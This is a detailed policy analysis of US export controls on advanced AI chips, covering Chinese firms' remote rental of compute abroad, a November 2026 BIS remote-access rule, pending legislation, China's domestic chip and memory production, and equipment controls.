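A Chinese company can train a model on American chips by renting them in a data center abroad and using them over the internet, which is called remote access. Until November 2026 this was legal even for chips that BIS would not have let the company buy. BIS then issued a rule against large rentals, less than four weeks after Himes spoke at Brookings. The rule restricts rentals indirectly, by requiring licenses for the chips rather than for the rental.

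### Why renting was legal

Export controls cover goods, software and technology that cross a border. In January 2009 BIS advised that selling computing capacity over a network was outside its regulations, and it repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The customer receives the results of a calculation while the machine stays where it is. BIS took the same view of letting a foreigner use a program on an American server, as long as the program itself could not be downloaded.

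An AI developer can train an entire model on rented chips. The developer sends its training data and code to the data center, runs the training from its own offices and downloads the finished model as a file. The data are easy to move. At about four bytes per token, the 20 trillion tokens in the earlier example take up 80 terabytes, which fits on four large hard drives. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of training data and rented about 300 Nvidia servers there. The trip apparently broke no law, according to Asia Times.

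Chinese companies had less freedom to own chips abroad than to rent them. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company is located. The Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed this in May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary therefore couldn't buy H100s without a license. But it could rent them from a Malaysian company that hadn't needed a license to buy them, because operators from outside China could resell access as a cloud service, as TechSpot explains.

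BIS could have stopped much of this earlier by attaching conditions to the chips it allowed abroad, but it chose not to, according to Tan (2026) in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that would have limited such rentals. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

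### Who rents, and how much

Alibaba and ByteDance have trained some of their latest language models in Southeast Asia. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) says they used H20s, while TechSpot says the clusters typically use stronger chips from the H100 and A100 families. Both could be correct if they refer to different data centers.

Tan describes two other rentals. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center to train AI for finance and science. In December 2025, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. Together, those chips can do arithmetic about as fast as 34,000 H100s.

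Tan considers 2,300 Blackwell chips enough to adapt an existing frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. That probably understates their value. If they are as fast as B200s, they could finish the training run in the earlier example in about 133 days. DeepSeek trained V3 on fewer, slower chips. The 2,300 chips would be too few for the largest American runs, but a start-up can still rent enough to train a serious model.

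Much of the new data center capacity in Southeast Asia will serve Chinese customers who have reserved it for five to seven years. The operators are often Chinese too. Caixin Global (2026) reported in August that Chinese cloud companies and data center operators were expanding in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. These companies need licenses to install their own advanced American chips, but they can provide the building, power and cooling for chips that others own.

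Nobody knows how much compute Chinese companies rent in total, because operators don't publish their customer lists. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that remote access supplies about a quarter of China's AI compute. Figures from the South China Morning Post, repeated by the Russian trade site ServerNews, put remote access at the equivalent of one million H100s in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure fits the think tank's estimate, since China's total compute is roughly four million H100-equivalents.

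The evidence on how many chips Chinese companies rent is weak. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May 2026, concludes that they could be renting anything from 670,000 H100-equivalents to about nine million, which is all the American AI chips that anyone could rent. The upper figure is based on Epoch AI's estimate that companies sold about 20 million H100-equivalents of these chips from 2022 through 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services leaves about 16 million, and subtracting the chips set aside for American frontier developers leaves about nine million.

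The top of that range is impossible in practice, since it would leave nothing for any other customer. The bottom, 670,000 H100-equivalents, is more useful. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents from legal purchases, smuggling and its own factories at the end of 2025. Adding the rented chips would make rentals 26% of the combined total. A quarter is therefore a reasonable working figure, but the true share could be much higher.

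ChinaTalk estimated China's total compute in two ways. One analyst added up chip shipments, smuggling, domestic production and rented Western capacity, and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A colleague estimated how much compute China's AI companies would need for their work and got 2.8 million. The colleague admits that the second estimate involved much guesswork, and the agreement between the two totals is little help in working out how much of the compute is rented.

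On these figures, renting supplies at least as much compute as smuggling does. Renting also suits developers better in some ways, because they get a working cluster with fast links and technical support, whereas smuggled chips often arrive in small lots.

### The license for serving Chinese customers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the new rule on public display on November 16, 2026, and it took effect on November 19. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), uses "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence" because an executive order changed the government's term, but it refers to the same chips.

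Its main new provision requires a license to send advanced AI chips to any foreign data center if the exporter knows that the data center will provide a significant volume of compute to companies from Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. More than 20 countries, including China, are under such an embargo. A company is covered if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of these places, even if the data center serves it through a reseller. BIS will review applications case by case, so it can still approve a rental.

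The rule sets the limit for "significant" at 12 million points of total processing performance, the score that BIS already uses for single chips. The scores of all the chips concerned are added together:

number of chips × score per chip > 12,000,000

An H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the limit. A B200 scores 36,000, so it takes 334 to exceed it. If the servers in Kuala Lumpur held eight H100s each and INF Tech's chips were as fast as B200s, all the rentals described above were well over the limit.

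| Rental | Chips | Combined score | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers in Kuala Lumpur | 2,400 | 38 million | 3 |
| INF Tech in Indonesia | 2,300 | 83 million | 7 |
| Tencent, from a Japanese provider | 15,000 | 540 million | 45 |

The limit leaves Chinese companies enough compute for small experiments or a modest service, but too little for a large training run. The run in the earlier example would take about two and a half years on 760 H100s. An operator also can't avoid the limit by splitting a cluster between two buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, explains that data centers count as one if a network lets them share resources and balance work between them.

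Several unconnected data centers could each stay below the limit, though. Twenty of them could offer Chinese customers about 15,000 H100s in total. That would be a poor way to train one large model, because the chips have to constantly exchange corrections to the model. It would work much better for serving users, since each site can run its own copy of a finished model.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show people, because BIS says they are less of a threat to national security. The exemption matters most to companies like ByteDance, whose apps depend on recommendations. But the same chips can often train a language model, and the data center's operator would have to notice if a tenant switched to doing that. Cloud companies generally say they don't monitor what their customers run, although Tan notes that they have the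 technical means to do so.

### Licenses for five more countries

BIS also now requires a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese customer is involved, citing the risk of diversion. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

This requirement does not apply to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, provided the exporter reports the shipments. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes the reports as monthly. Microsoft can therefore equip a data center in Malaysia without a license under this provision, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. Both still need a separate license to serve Chinese customers, because that rule has no exception for American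 companies.

A country license lets BIS examine a buyer before the chips leave, which might have revealed earlier that Megaspeed's purchases did not match its data centers. The remote access license covers chips that stay where they are supposed to be but are rented to a Chinese customer. Japan is not on the list of five countries, so BIS would have to rely on the remote access license to stop another deal like Tencent's.

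BIS also threatens governments that tolerate evasion. The United States may restrict imports from their countries, require more licenses or put companies involved in the evasion on the Entity List. The rule does not define how much evasion would trigger these measures. Other provisions formally repeal the AI Diffusion Rule and tighten the checks on factories that make chips for foreign designers.

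### What exporters have to know, and by when

An exporter breaks the remote access provision only if it knew about the prohibited use at the time of the transaction. In US export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it if a company deliberately avoided finding out, so a server maker can't protect itself by not asking a new Malaysian customer who will use 10,000 chips. The rule requires chip exporters and data centers to investigate their customers, including for any indirect Chinese ownership or control.

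A careful exporter can still be deceived. Tan mentions anonymous shell companies and private networks that disguise a user's location, and a developer can also spread its work across several data centers. A company's plans can change after an honest sale. If a data center that bought its chips for other customers later provides significant compute to Chinese ones, the rule also requires its owner or operator to get a license for the change.

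Press accounts differ on the deadlines and on which data centers the rule covers. Johnson (2026) writes in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that companies with pending or ongoing chip sales have 90 days to get licenses. But the text of the rule gives the 90 days to data centers that were already providing significant compute to Chinese companies. Counted from November 19, that period ends on February 17, 2027. New shipments have needed licenses since November 19, except for certain goods already in transit, which get 30 days.

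Johnson also describes the restrictions as applying to data centers *in* embargoed countries, but under the rule's text they depend on where the customer is headquartered. On Johnson's reading, a data center in Malaysia could keep serving Beijing, which BIS wanted to stop.

The rule is an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public could comment. Comments are open until January 19, 2027, and BIS may change the rule afterward. Morrison Foerster expects the 12 million limit and the method for adding up linked data centers to be among the main issues for companies.

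### A Malaysian data center with a Chinese tenant

Suppose a Malaysian company buys 4,000 B200s in early 2026 and rents 3,000 of them to a developer in Beijing for five years. The seller needs no license, because Malaysia is not yet on the list and neither the buyer nor its parent is Chinese. The Malaysian company doesn't need a license to rent them out either. The Beijing developer gets the arithmetic speed of about 6,800 H100s, although it could not legally have bought any B200s.

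If the Malaysian company wants another 2,000 chips after November 19, the seller will need a license because the chips are going to Malaysia. If the seller knows that the data center will use more than the permitted quantity for the Beijing developer, it will also need a license under the remote access provision. An American-owned data center in Malaysia could avoid the first requirement but not the second.

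The 3,000 chips already rented have a combined score of 108 million, nine times the limit. To keep renting all of them to its tenant, the Malaysian company must obtain a license, not just apply for one, by February 17. It can instead reduce the rental to 333 chips and offer the rest to other customers. If it does neither, under the rule it will "face future export restrictions".

That threat should worry a company that plans to keep growing. AI chips become outdated quickly, and a data center that can't buy the next two generations will lose customers. Losing a Chinese tenant costs less if others are waiting for the same chips, although the company may have to break a long contract. But a company that already has all the chips it wants could collect five years of rent and accept the ban.

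### How much the rule can stop

Under the rule, BIS regulates the chips that make rentals possible but not the rental contracts, so it has much more power before a shipment than afterward. This makes the rule better at preventing new rentals than at ending existing ones. The October 2026 forecast that remote access would nearly triple by the end of 2027 depended largely on chips that data centers had yet to install. If BIS refuses most licenses, much of that growth won't happen, but the existing million H100-equivalents are harder to take away.

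Operators may also dispute BIS's claims in the rule about chips already installed. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements on the legal status of earlier deployments "contestable". Operators can cite the advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014, and the May 2026 guidance in which BIS said that legitimate operators following the regulations did not have to stop using their chips until further notice. BIS can answer that the new rule is that notice, but this doesn't make the earlier rentals illegal retroactively.

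The remote access provision may not cover some rented chips. According to Morrison Foerster, it covers chips in the regular control categories. The H20 falls just outside those categories, and the United States restricted its sale to China through a separate demand to Nvidia. If Alibaba and ByteDance are renting H20s in Southeast Asia, as Semafor reported, they may be able to continue.

Data centers inside the United States are a larger gap. A sale from Nvidia to an American cloud company for use in Virginia is not an export, so it needs no export license, and Chinese companies can still rent those chips. Tan thinks some probably do but that most prefer data centers in other countries, because Washington can collect intelligence more easily at home. With fewer foreign data centers available to them, they may become more willing to use American ones.

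Forecasts of delays at Moonshot and Z.ai suggest that the rule will hurt Chinese developers despite these gaps, but they appeared before BIS had refused anyone a license under the rule. The largest uncertainty is still how strict BIS will be. It approved nearly 900,000 chips for direct sale to China under another case-by-case policy.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could let BIS regulate the rental itself. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would add remote access to the activities covered by the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, alongside exports, shipments from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country. It defines remote access as a foreign person using an item under US jurisdiction over a network from a different physical location. The Act would cover only uses that the Commerce Secretary has determined could seriously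 threaten national security or foreign policy.

The bill would cover chips that were never exported. A developer in Beijing who logs in to a server in Virginia is a foreign person using a chip in another location, so BIS could require a license. It could do the same for chips that a Malaysian company installed years ago, without having to find a new shipment or a change of use. The bill also covers reckless or negligent access, whereas the November rule depends on knowledge. The bill doesn't lower the standard of proof for crimes.

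The bill would restrict rentals only if BIS wrote regulations, and BIS would first have to inform two congressional committees of the security risk, the method and the likely economic effects. The committees would have no veto. An administration that didn't want to restrict cloud access could leave the power unused.

The House passed the bill on January 12, 2026 by 369 votes to 22, with 39 members not voting, according to the Congressional Record. Its sponsor, Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, calls cloud rentals the "weakest link" in the export controls. The House bill was still in the Senate Banking Committee in August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*. A companion bill by Senator David McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, went to the same committee in December 2025, according to WTFVote's *Remote Access Security Act*.

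An earlier version passed the House in 2024 and also stalled in the Senate. The current bills expire when the new Congress begins in January 2027, and supporters would then have to start again. The November rule may make that harder, because senators can now argue that BIS has dealt with the problem. But a later administration can repeal a BIS rule much more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

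### Objections from industry and host countries

Cloud companies object mainly to having to check their customers. BIS already has trouble enforcing the controls on physical chips, so most of the vetting would fall on the operators. They would have to find out who owns each large customer and perhaps distinguish a training run from video streaming or data storage. Tan expects this to raise their costs and reduce their revenue. He suggests focusing the checks on companies connected to the Entity List and on customers that use more than a certain amount of compute. The 12 million limit similarly spares operators whose Chinese customers are all small.

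Nvidia argues more broadly that access to American compute keeps foreign developers dependent on American technology. If the rules become too burdensome, data centers in Southeast Asia might buy Chinese chips instead, and governments there might adopt Chinese technical standards too. This objection is weak for now because China has too few AI chips for its own companies and little to export, but it would become much stronger if Chinese production grew. The market is also worth competing for, since Tan cites forecasts that Southeast Asia's data center market will exceed $30 billion by 2030.

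The host countries would lose Chinese customers, and the US government would decide whom companies on their soil may serve. The five-country list adds another grievance, because a Malaysian company needs a license for chips that an American company can install in Malaysia without one. US officials can defend this by arguing that American companies are easier for them to inspect and punish, but Malaysian operators will still see it as help for their American competitors.

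Some American critics worry that the US would lose information if it restricted these rentals. US law allows intelligence agencies to collect data from American cloud providers on foreigners abroad, so a Chinese developer that rents from one may reveal what it is working on. That is a reason to be careful about restricting rentals from American companies. It is much less convincing for data centers owned by Indonesian or Malaysian companies, where American agencies have no such legal access.

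China could also retaliate. When the United States extended its controls to majority-owned subsidiaries of restricted Chinese companies in 2025, China imposed sweeping limits on exports of rare earths, the metals used in powerful magnets. China makes 93% of the world's magnets, and American arms manufacturers need them. The two governments then suspended their measures for a year. Tan argues that the United States should hold off on cloud restrictions until Chinese AI becomes more dangerous, because it can use them as a threat only until it imposes them.

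Waiting has a drawback too, because every year of unrestricted renting gives Chinese developers more trained models and more long contracts. It also weakens Washington's bargaining position on chip sales, since a company that can rent a B200 in Johor, the Malaysian state beside Singapore, has little reason to accept strict conditions on buying an H200. BIS reviews remote access licenses case by case, so it can still offer some approvals in return for concessions. If it offers many, Chinese companies will keep much of the compute that the rule was meant to take away.

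## Chips made in China

The United States can refuse a license to export an Nvidia chip to China, but it cannot use licensing to block a chip that Huawei designs and a Chinese factory makes. How long restrictions can protect the American lead therefore depends heavily on Chinese production. According to *Recursive Self-Denial*, a study by the research firm Rhodium Group, growth in Chinese chipmaking becomes the main influence on the compute gap toward 2030 if Washington closes China's other routes to compute.

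China's output of AI chips is still small. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the largest Chinese maker, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. But Chinese companies supplied 41% of their home market in 2025, according to the market research firm IDC, and Huawei made about half of those sales. Chan told Congress that Nvidia alone had at least 90% of that market before 2023. The Chinese share could rise even while developers were short of chips, because American restrictions had removed the strongest competitor.

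To make an AI chip, a company designs the processor, a factory prints it on silicon, a second factory makes the memory, and a packaging plant joins the processor and memory. The step with the least capacity limits how many finished chips can be made.

### Design and software

Huawei, Cambricon, Biren and about ten other Chinese companies design AI chips. Most still lay out and check their designs with software from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, according to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Beijing is backing Chinese alternatives such as Empyrean.

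Customers have more trouble with the software that runs on the finished chips. Most Chinese developers wrote their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and have to adapt and retest them for another company's chips. The Chinese makers' systems are also incompatible with one another, so work done for a Huawei chip helps little with a Cambricon one. Huawei made its latest chip, the Ascend 950PR, more compatible with CUDA, which Chan expects to make switching easier.

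### Printing the processor

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading chipmaker, makes its best processors with a 7-nanometer process. The number is a label for a generation of technology, and lower numbers mean smaller, more efficient transistors. TSMC makes Nvidia's Blackwell chips with a 4-nanometer process.

SMIC is behind mainly because it cannot buy extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns with light of a very short wavelength. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and the Netherlands has kept them out of China since 2019 at American urging. SMIC uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Their light has a wavelength 14 times as long, so SMIC has to print each fine pattern in several exposures, which must line up almost perfectly.

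Every additional exposure takes time and can ruin chips. If each one spoils 1% of the chips, a design that needs 30 more exposures than it would with EUV produces only 74% as many working chips. SMIC doesn't publish the yield (the share of chips that work) for its AI chips, but Chan says that multiple exposures severely reduce yield and raise the cost of each chip.

Chinese factories make 7-nanometer chips for phones and AI, according to the select committee. Its statement that SMIC has yet to make advanced processors at production volume is therefore true only of processes finer than 7 nanometers.

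Chan, citing the newspaper Nikkei, puts China's advanced output at 20,000 wafers a year, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years. A wafer is the silicon disc on which a factory prints many chips at once. The current figure looks too low for the number of chips Chinese companies plan to make. About 90 large processors fit on a wafer, and if 40% of them work, each wafer yields 36. Huawei expects to make 750,000 of its 950PR chips in 2026 and Cambricon plans 500,000 chips. Together these would take about 35,000 wafers, or 70,000 if each chip contains two large pieces of silicon, and phone chips would need more. The numbers fit much better if Nikkei's figure is per month, which is how the industry usually states capacity.

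If so, China can fabricate far more AI processors than it is selling. Even at a yield of 20%, the two companies' plans would require at most about 140,000 of 240,000 wafers a year. Chan called fabrication the main near-term bottleneck in April 2026, but evidence since then suggests that memory is now the tighter limit.

### Memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips that sits beside the processor and supplies it with data. The maker thins the chips, runs thousands of vertical connections through them and bonds them in layers. One bad layer can spoil the stack, so if each layer succeeds 95% of the time, 66% of eight-layer stacks work and 54% of twelve-layer stacks do.

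Three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM): SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Washington has restricted HBM sales to China since December 2024. China's main maker of working memory, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), had a record year in 2026 with ordinary products. But Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year* that no Chinese company was producing HBM in volume by late November.

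Huawei ships chips with what it calls its own HBM, but it hasn't named the manufacturer. It also plans to disclose a design with twice as many data connections per unit of area as the stacks Samsung and SK hynix now mass-produce, according to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026). More connections can carry more data at once. Even with a good design, Huawei would need a factory that could make millions of stacks. If each stack holds 16 gigabytes, a 950PR needs seven for its 112 gigabytes, and 750,000 chips need more than five million.

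*HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) reports that Huawei has told some clients to find their own high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT. Smugglers bring HBM into China through Hong Kong, disguised with decoy processors. Huawei probably doesn't have enough HBM, since it is asking customers to supply a part that is illegal to export to them without a license.

Rising prices are another sign of a shortage. The Russian trade site CNews reported in September 2026 that Chinese makers had raised the prices of new AI chips by up to 50% in two months as foreign memory became more expensive. Epoch AI's estimate of less than 4% of Nvidia's output already includes stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM and slower substitutes. Epoch AI thinks Huawei could remain at around 1% through 2028 if it had only Chinese-made HBM.

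In the last step, packaging, a plant mounts the processor and the memory stacks side by side on a base with very fine wiring. A mistake here can waste a good processor and several good stacks. But China has large packaging companies, including JCET and Tongfu, and neither Chan nor Epoch AI names packaging as the main limit on Huawei.

### Huawei's chip against Nvidia's

The table tests Feith's figure of a five- to eightfold gap between Nvidia's leading chips and Huawei's best. It compares the 950PR, which Huawei launched in early 2026, with the fastest version of Nvidia's B300, the strongest Blackwell chip. The 950PR's speeds come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*, and its memory and power figures come from a report by TrendForce, a market research firm, on the chip's launch.

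| | Huawei 950PR | Nvidia B300 | Nvidia's multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trillions of 8-bit operations per second | 1,000 | about 5,000 | 5 |
| Trillions of 4-bit operations per second | 2,000 | about 15,000 | 7.5 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 112 | 288 | 2.6 |
| Memory speed (terabytes per second) | 1.4 | 8.0 | 5.7 |
| Power (watts) | 600 | 1,400 | 2.3 |

Feith's range therefore holds for arithmetic and memory speed. The gap in efficiency is smaller because Nvidia's B300 also draws much more power. Per watt, it does about twice as many 8-bit operations as the 950PR and three times as many 4-bit ones. China has plenty of electricity, so efficiency matters less there than the number of chips.

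The size of the gap depends on which chips are compared. Huawei's older 910C does about 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and Nvidia's B300 is only about three times as fast at these operations. But Nvidia planned to ship Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, from the second half of 2026. Rubin reads its memory at 22 terabytes a second, almost 16 times as fast as the 950PR, so Feith's range is too low if Rubin counts as Nvidia's current chip. Feith said the gap could widen to 17 times by 2027.

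The newer 950PR's memory is less than half as fast as the 910C's, which reads 3.2 terabytes a second. Huawei built the 950PR mainly for recommendations and for reading users' prompts, which depend more on arithmetic than on memory speed. It planned a separate chip, the 950DT, for the last quarter of 2026 to write the answers and train new models, which need faster memory. Using two chips lets Huawei save its best memory for that work.

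In September 2026 Huawei moved the training version of its next-generation Ascend chip, the 960DT, forward by three quarters, while admitting that supply could not keep up with demand, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026). ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) reports that the chip should arrive in the first quarter of 2027 with 288 gigabytes of memory running at 9.6 terabytes a second. On paper this beats the B300's memory, but some clients have to find their own memory for the 960DT.

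### Many weak chips

Huawei does not expect its individual chips to match Nvidia's. It told customers in September 2025 that mainland China would lag in manufacturing processes "for a relatively long time", and that its strategy was to connect many chips into single systems. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 of its 910C chips, which together do about 1.7 times as much 16-bit arithmetic as the 72 B300s in one of Nvidia's racks.

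But the Huawei system uses more than five times as many chips, and linking them does not increase China's total compute.

A 950PR scores 8,000 under the American rules, about half the score of an H100. If Huawei makes all 750,000, they will add about 380,000 H100-equivalents. That is roughly a tenth of China's estimated stock of compute, and less than the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong would add. The Institute for Progress, whose figures Feith cited, expected Huawei to make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026, or up to about 370,000 H100s. It put American production at 6.89 million B300s.

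Huawei's plan is therefore near the top of what outsiders thought possible. It would also be a large increase, since US officials had estimated that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. Yet the full 750,000 chips would be only about 2% of the American figure cited earlier.

### Controls on chipmaking equipment

A chip adds to a country's compute once and is outdated within a few years, while a lithography machine can keep making chips for decades. Feith therefore thinks controls on chipmaking equipment, which determine what China will be able to make for itself, may matter more than any others.

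Controls on chipmaking equipment also take effect more slowly than controls on chips. If BIS blocks a shipment of H200s, a Chinese developer has fewer chips that month. If it blocks an etching machine, the loss appears only when a factory would have started using it, perhaps two years later, and a factory that stocked up beforehand may lose nothing for some time. But the equipment supplier keeps some influence after the sale, because chipmaking machines need spare parts, software updates and visits from engineers, whereas an Nvidia chip works for years without any help from Nvidia.

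The United States also needs other countries to cooperate on these controls. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are American toolmakers, but ASML is Dutch and Tokyo Electron is Japanese. If Washington stops American companies from selling a machine to China and the Netherlands or Japan allows the sale of a similar one, China still gets a machine and an American company loses the sale. Feith said American toolmakers can also avoid some US restrictions by exporting from other countries.

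The largest gap in the equipment controls is legal sales. The ban on EUV machines covers all of China, but many controls on older equipment apply only to particular factories. A Chinese company can buy a DUV machine for a plant that makes car chips, but not for SMIC's most advanced plants. The select committee found that China's share of ASML's DUV sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024. Five Chinese companies already under US restrictions were among the big toolmakers' top customers in those years.

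The committee's best-known figure, $38 billion of Chinese purchases in 2024, comes from its October 2025 investigation, *Selling the Forges of the Future*. The committee describes the figure in one place as spending on products and services from major foreign companies such as the five named above, and in another as China's total spending on foreign chipmaking equipment. The first description is probably more accurate, since it names the sellers and includes servicing.

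The $38 billion is best read as a measure of how much Chinese chipmaking still depends on foreign suppliers, not of smuggling or spending on AI chips. Much of the equipment went legally to factories that make ordinary chips for cars and appliances. Some of it could still help make AI chips, because a 7-nanometer line uses many of the same machines.

Officials have trouble tracking machines after delivery. American inspectors need permission from the Chinese authorities, may wait weeks or months for it, and visit under escort. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese factories were upgrading older ASML machines with second-hand parts and help from outside engineers, which let them keep making 7-nanometer chips without buying anything newly restricted.

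New factories are another problem. Reuters reported that Huali Microelectronics was preparing a 7-nanometer line in Shanghai. Huali was not on the Entity List when the committee wrote, and the committee warned that the company might have all the machines it needed before the United States and its allies agreed to restrict it. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would apply the controls to all of China and also restrict servicing.

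China is trying to replace the foreign machines. Naura and AMEC already supply etching and deposition equipment to advanced lines, and SMIC has begun testing a Chinese immersion DUV machine. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype EUV machine, though Chan expects commercial use to be years away. Cheap and reliable Chinese DUV machines would weaken the controls long before a Chinese EUV machine did, because SMIC already knows how to make AI chips with DUV.

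### Chips from foreign factories

A Chinese company can get around SMIC's limits by having a better factory abroad make the chips it designs. Huawei did this through Sophgo, another Chinese chip designer. In October 2024, researchers found a TSMC-made piece of silicon inside Huawei's Ascend 910B, although the United States had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. Sophgo had ordered nearly three million of these pieces as if they were for its own products.

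The 910C combines two such pieces, so three million would be enough for 1.5 million chips if none were defective. At 200,000 chips a year, Huawei would have needed more than seven years to make that many. Some of the chips cited as evidence of Chinese progress may therefore contain silicon from Taiwan.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which required factories to presume that any processor made with a process of 16 or 14 nanometers or finer was a restricted AI chip. Factories could set that presumption aside if BIS vouched for the designer, if they checked the chip themselves, or if one of 24 packaging companies on a BIS list confirmed that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors (이, 2026, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*).

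The limit of 30 billion transistors is less than half the 80 billion in an H100. The select committee pointed out that a designer could still stay just below that limit, leave out HBM, and get a chip whose performance exceeded US export limits. Many of those chips could then work together in a cluster.

The November 2026 rule that restricted rentals also addresses this. Checks by factories and packaging companies no longer count if the designer or its ultimate parent is in China, Russia or another country of concern. They also no longer count for designers in the five countries for which the rule added chip licenses, where a Chinese company might set up a front. The remaining options are acceptance of the designer by BIS itself or an export license. Temporary acceptance is available to companies that have applied for full approval, but not to designers with a Chinese location or parent, according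 to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's guide, *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*.

If the rule had been in force earlier, TSMC could not have relied on its own check of Sophgo's chip. A front company in Germany or Japan that hid its Chinese owners might still evade the rule. The rule also burdens honest companies. Six of the 24 packaging companies on the list are Korean, and 이 reports fears that they and Samsung's factories will lose orders from small designers in Southeast Asia.

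### The dependence argument

The main objection to chip restrictions is that they push China to build the industry they are meant to hold back. Jensen Huang made this case for years as Nvidia's chief executive, and David Sacks, who has advised Trump on technology, has made a similar argument. Most Chinese developers prefer Nvidia's chips and already write software for them. If they can't buy those chips, they buy Huawei's, which gives Huawei money for research and thousands of customers to find faults in its chips. Once the chips are good enough, Huawei can sell them abroad too. On this view, selling Nvidia's chips to China keeps Chinese developers tied to CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and lets Washington threaten to cut off access.

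Some evidence supports parts of this. Chan, who supports some controls, told Congress that the controls had stimulated China's chip industry and might speed up its development over the medium and long term. Chinese AI developers now work closely with Huawei and Cambricon to adapt models and chips to each other. They had much less reason to do so when Nvidia had at least 90% of the market.

Supporters of the restrictions reply that Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. China founded Hua Hong, now its second-largest chip manufacturer, in the 1990s and SMIC in 2000. In 2014 it set the goal of leading every major part of the industry by 2030, and the following year it made similar plans in *Made in China 2025*. Feith adds that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls to provoke it.

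This proves that the goal is older than the controls, but the controls could still have affected the effort. Chan thinks they made a large difference. He says the measures against Huawei under the first Trump administration and the controls of 2022 and 2023 turned an old ambition into a priority for the whole supply chain. The controls may well have brought forward spending that Beijing would have done anyway.

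Beijing's behavior since American chips became available again is stronger evidence against the dependence argument. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large companies to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia had made for them. Two months later Reuters reported that Beijing had barred foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove any already installed. In December, days after Trump opened sales of the H200, Sacks himself told Bloomberg that China was rejecting the chips, apparently because it wanted independence in semiconductors.

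Chinese companies do want the H200. They asked for more American chips than BIS would approve, and Beijing allowed Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance to order what reports put at more than 400,000. But none had arrived by April 2026, Feith said, and only a small part had by November. He suggested that self-reliance may not be the only reason: some officials may have been holding out for Blackwell chips, and some companies may already have had better chips through smuggling or rental.

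If Beijing imports only enough American chips to keep its best developers competitive and reserves other customers for Huawei, American sales will not create the dependence Huang hoped for. The select committee says China is already doing this, using Chinese chips for less demanding work and H200s for frontier models. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, said, "The purpose of importing is to catch up better."

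The dependence argument is also weaker while Chinese chips are scarce. Huawei already has more demand than it can meet, and it needs more memory and chipmaking machines to increase output, so gaining a customer who can't get an H200 doesn't let it make more chips. Extra demand can raise prices and attract investment, which may increase production in several years, but US chip sales to China would have little effect on Huawei's output before then. The argument would be stronger if Huawei had idle factories and needed buyers.

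That could happen if CXMT learns to make HBM in volume. Huawei would then have to compete for customers, and an American chip sold in China might replace a Chinese one. Even so, Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years through 2030, because Nvidia will keep improving its designs and will have manufacturing processes that Huawei cannot use.

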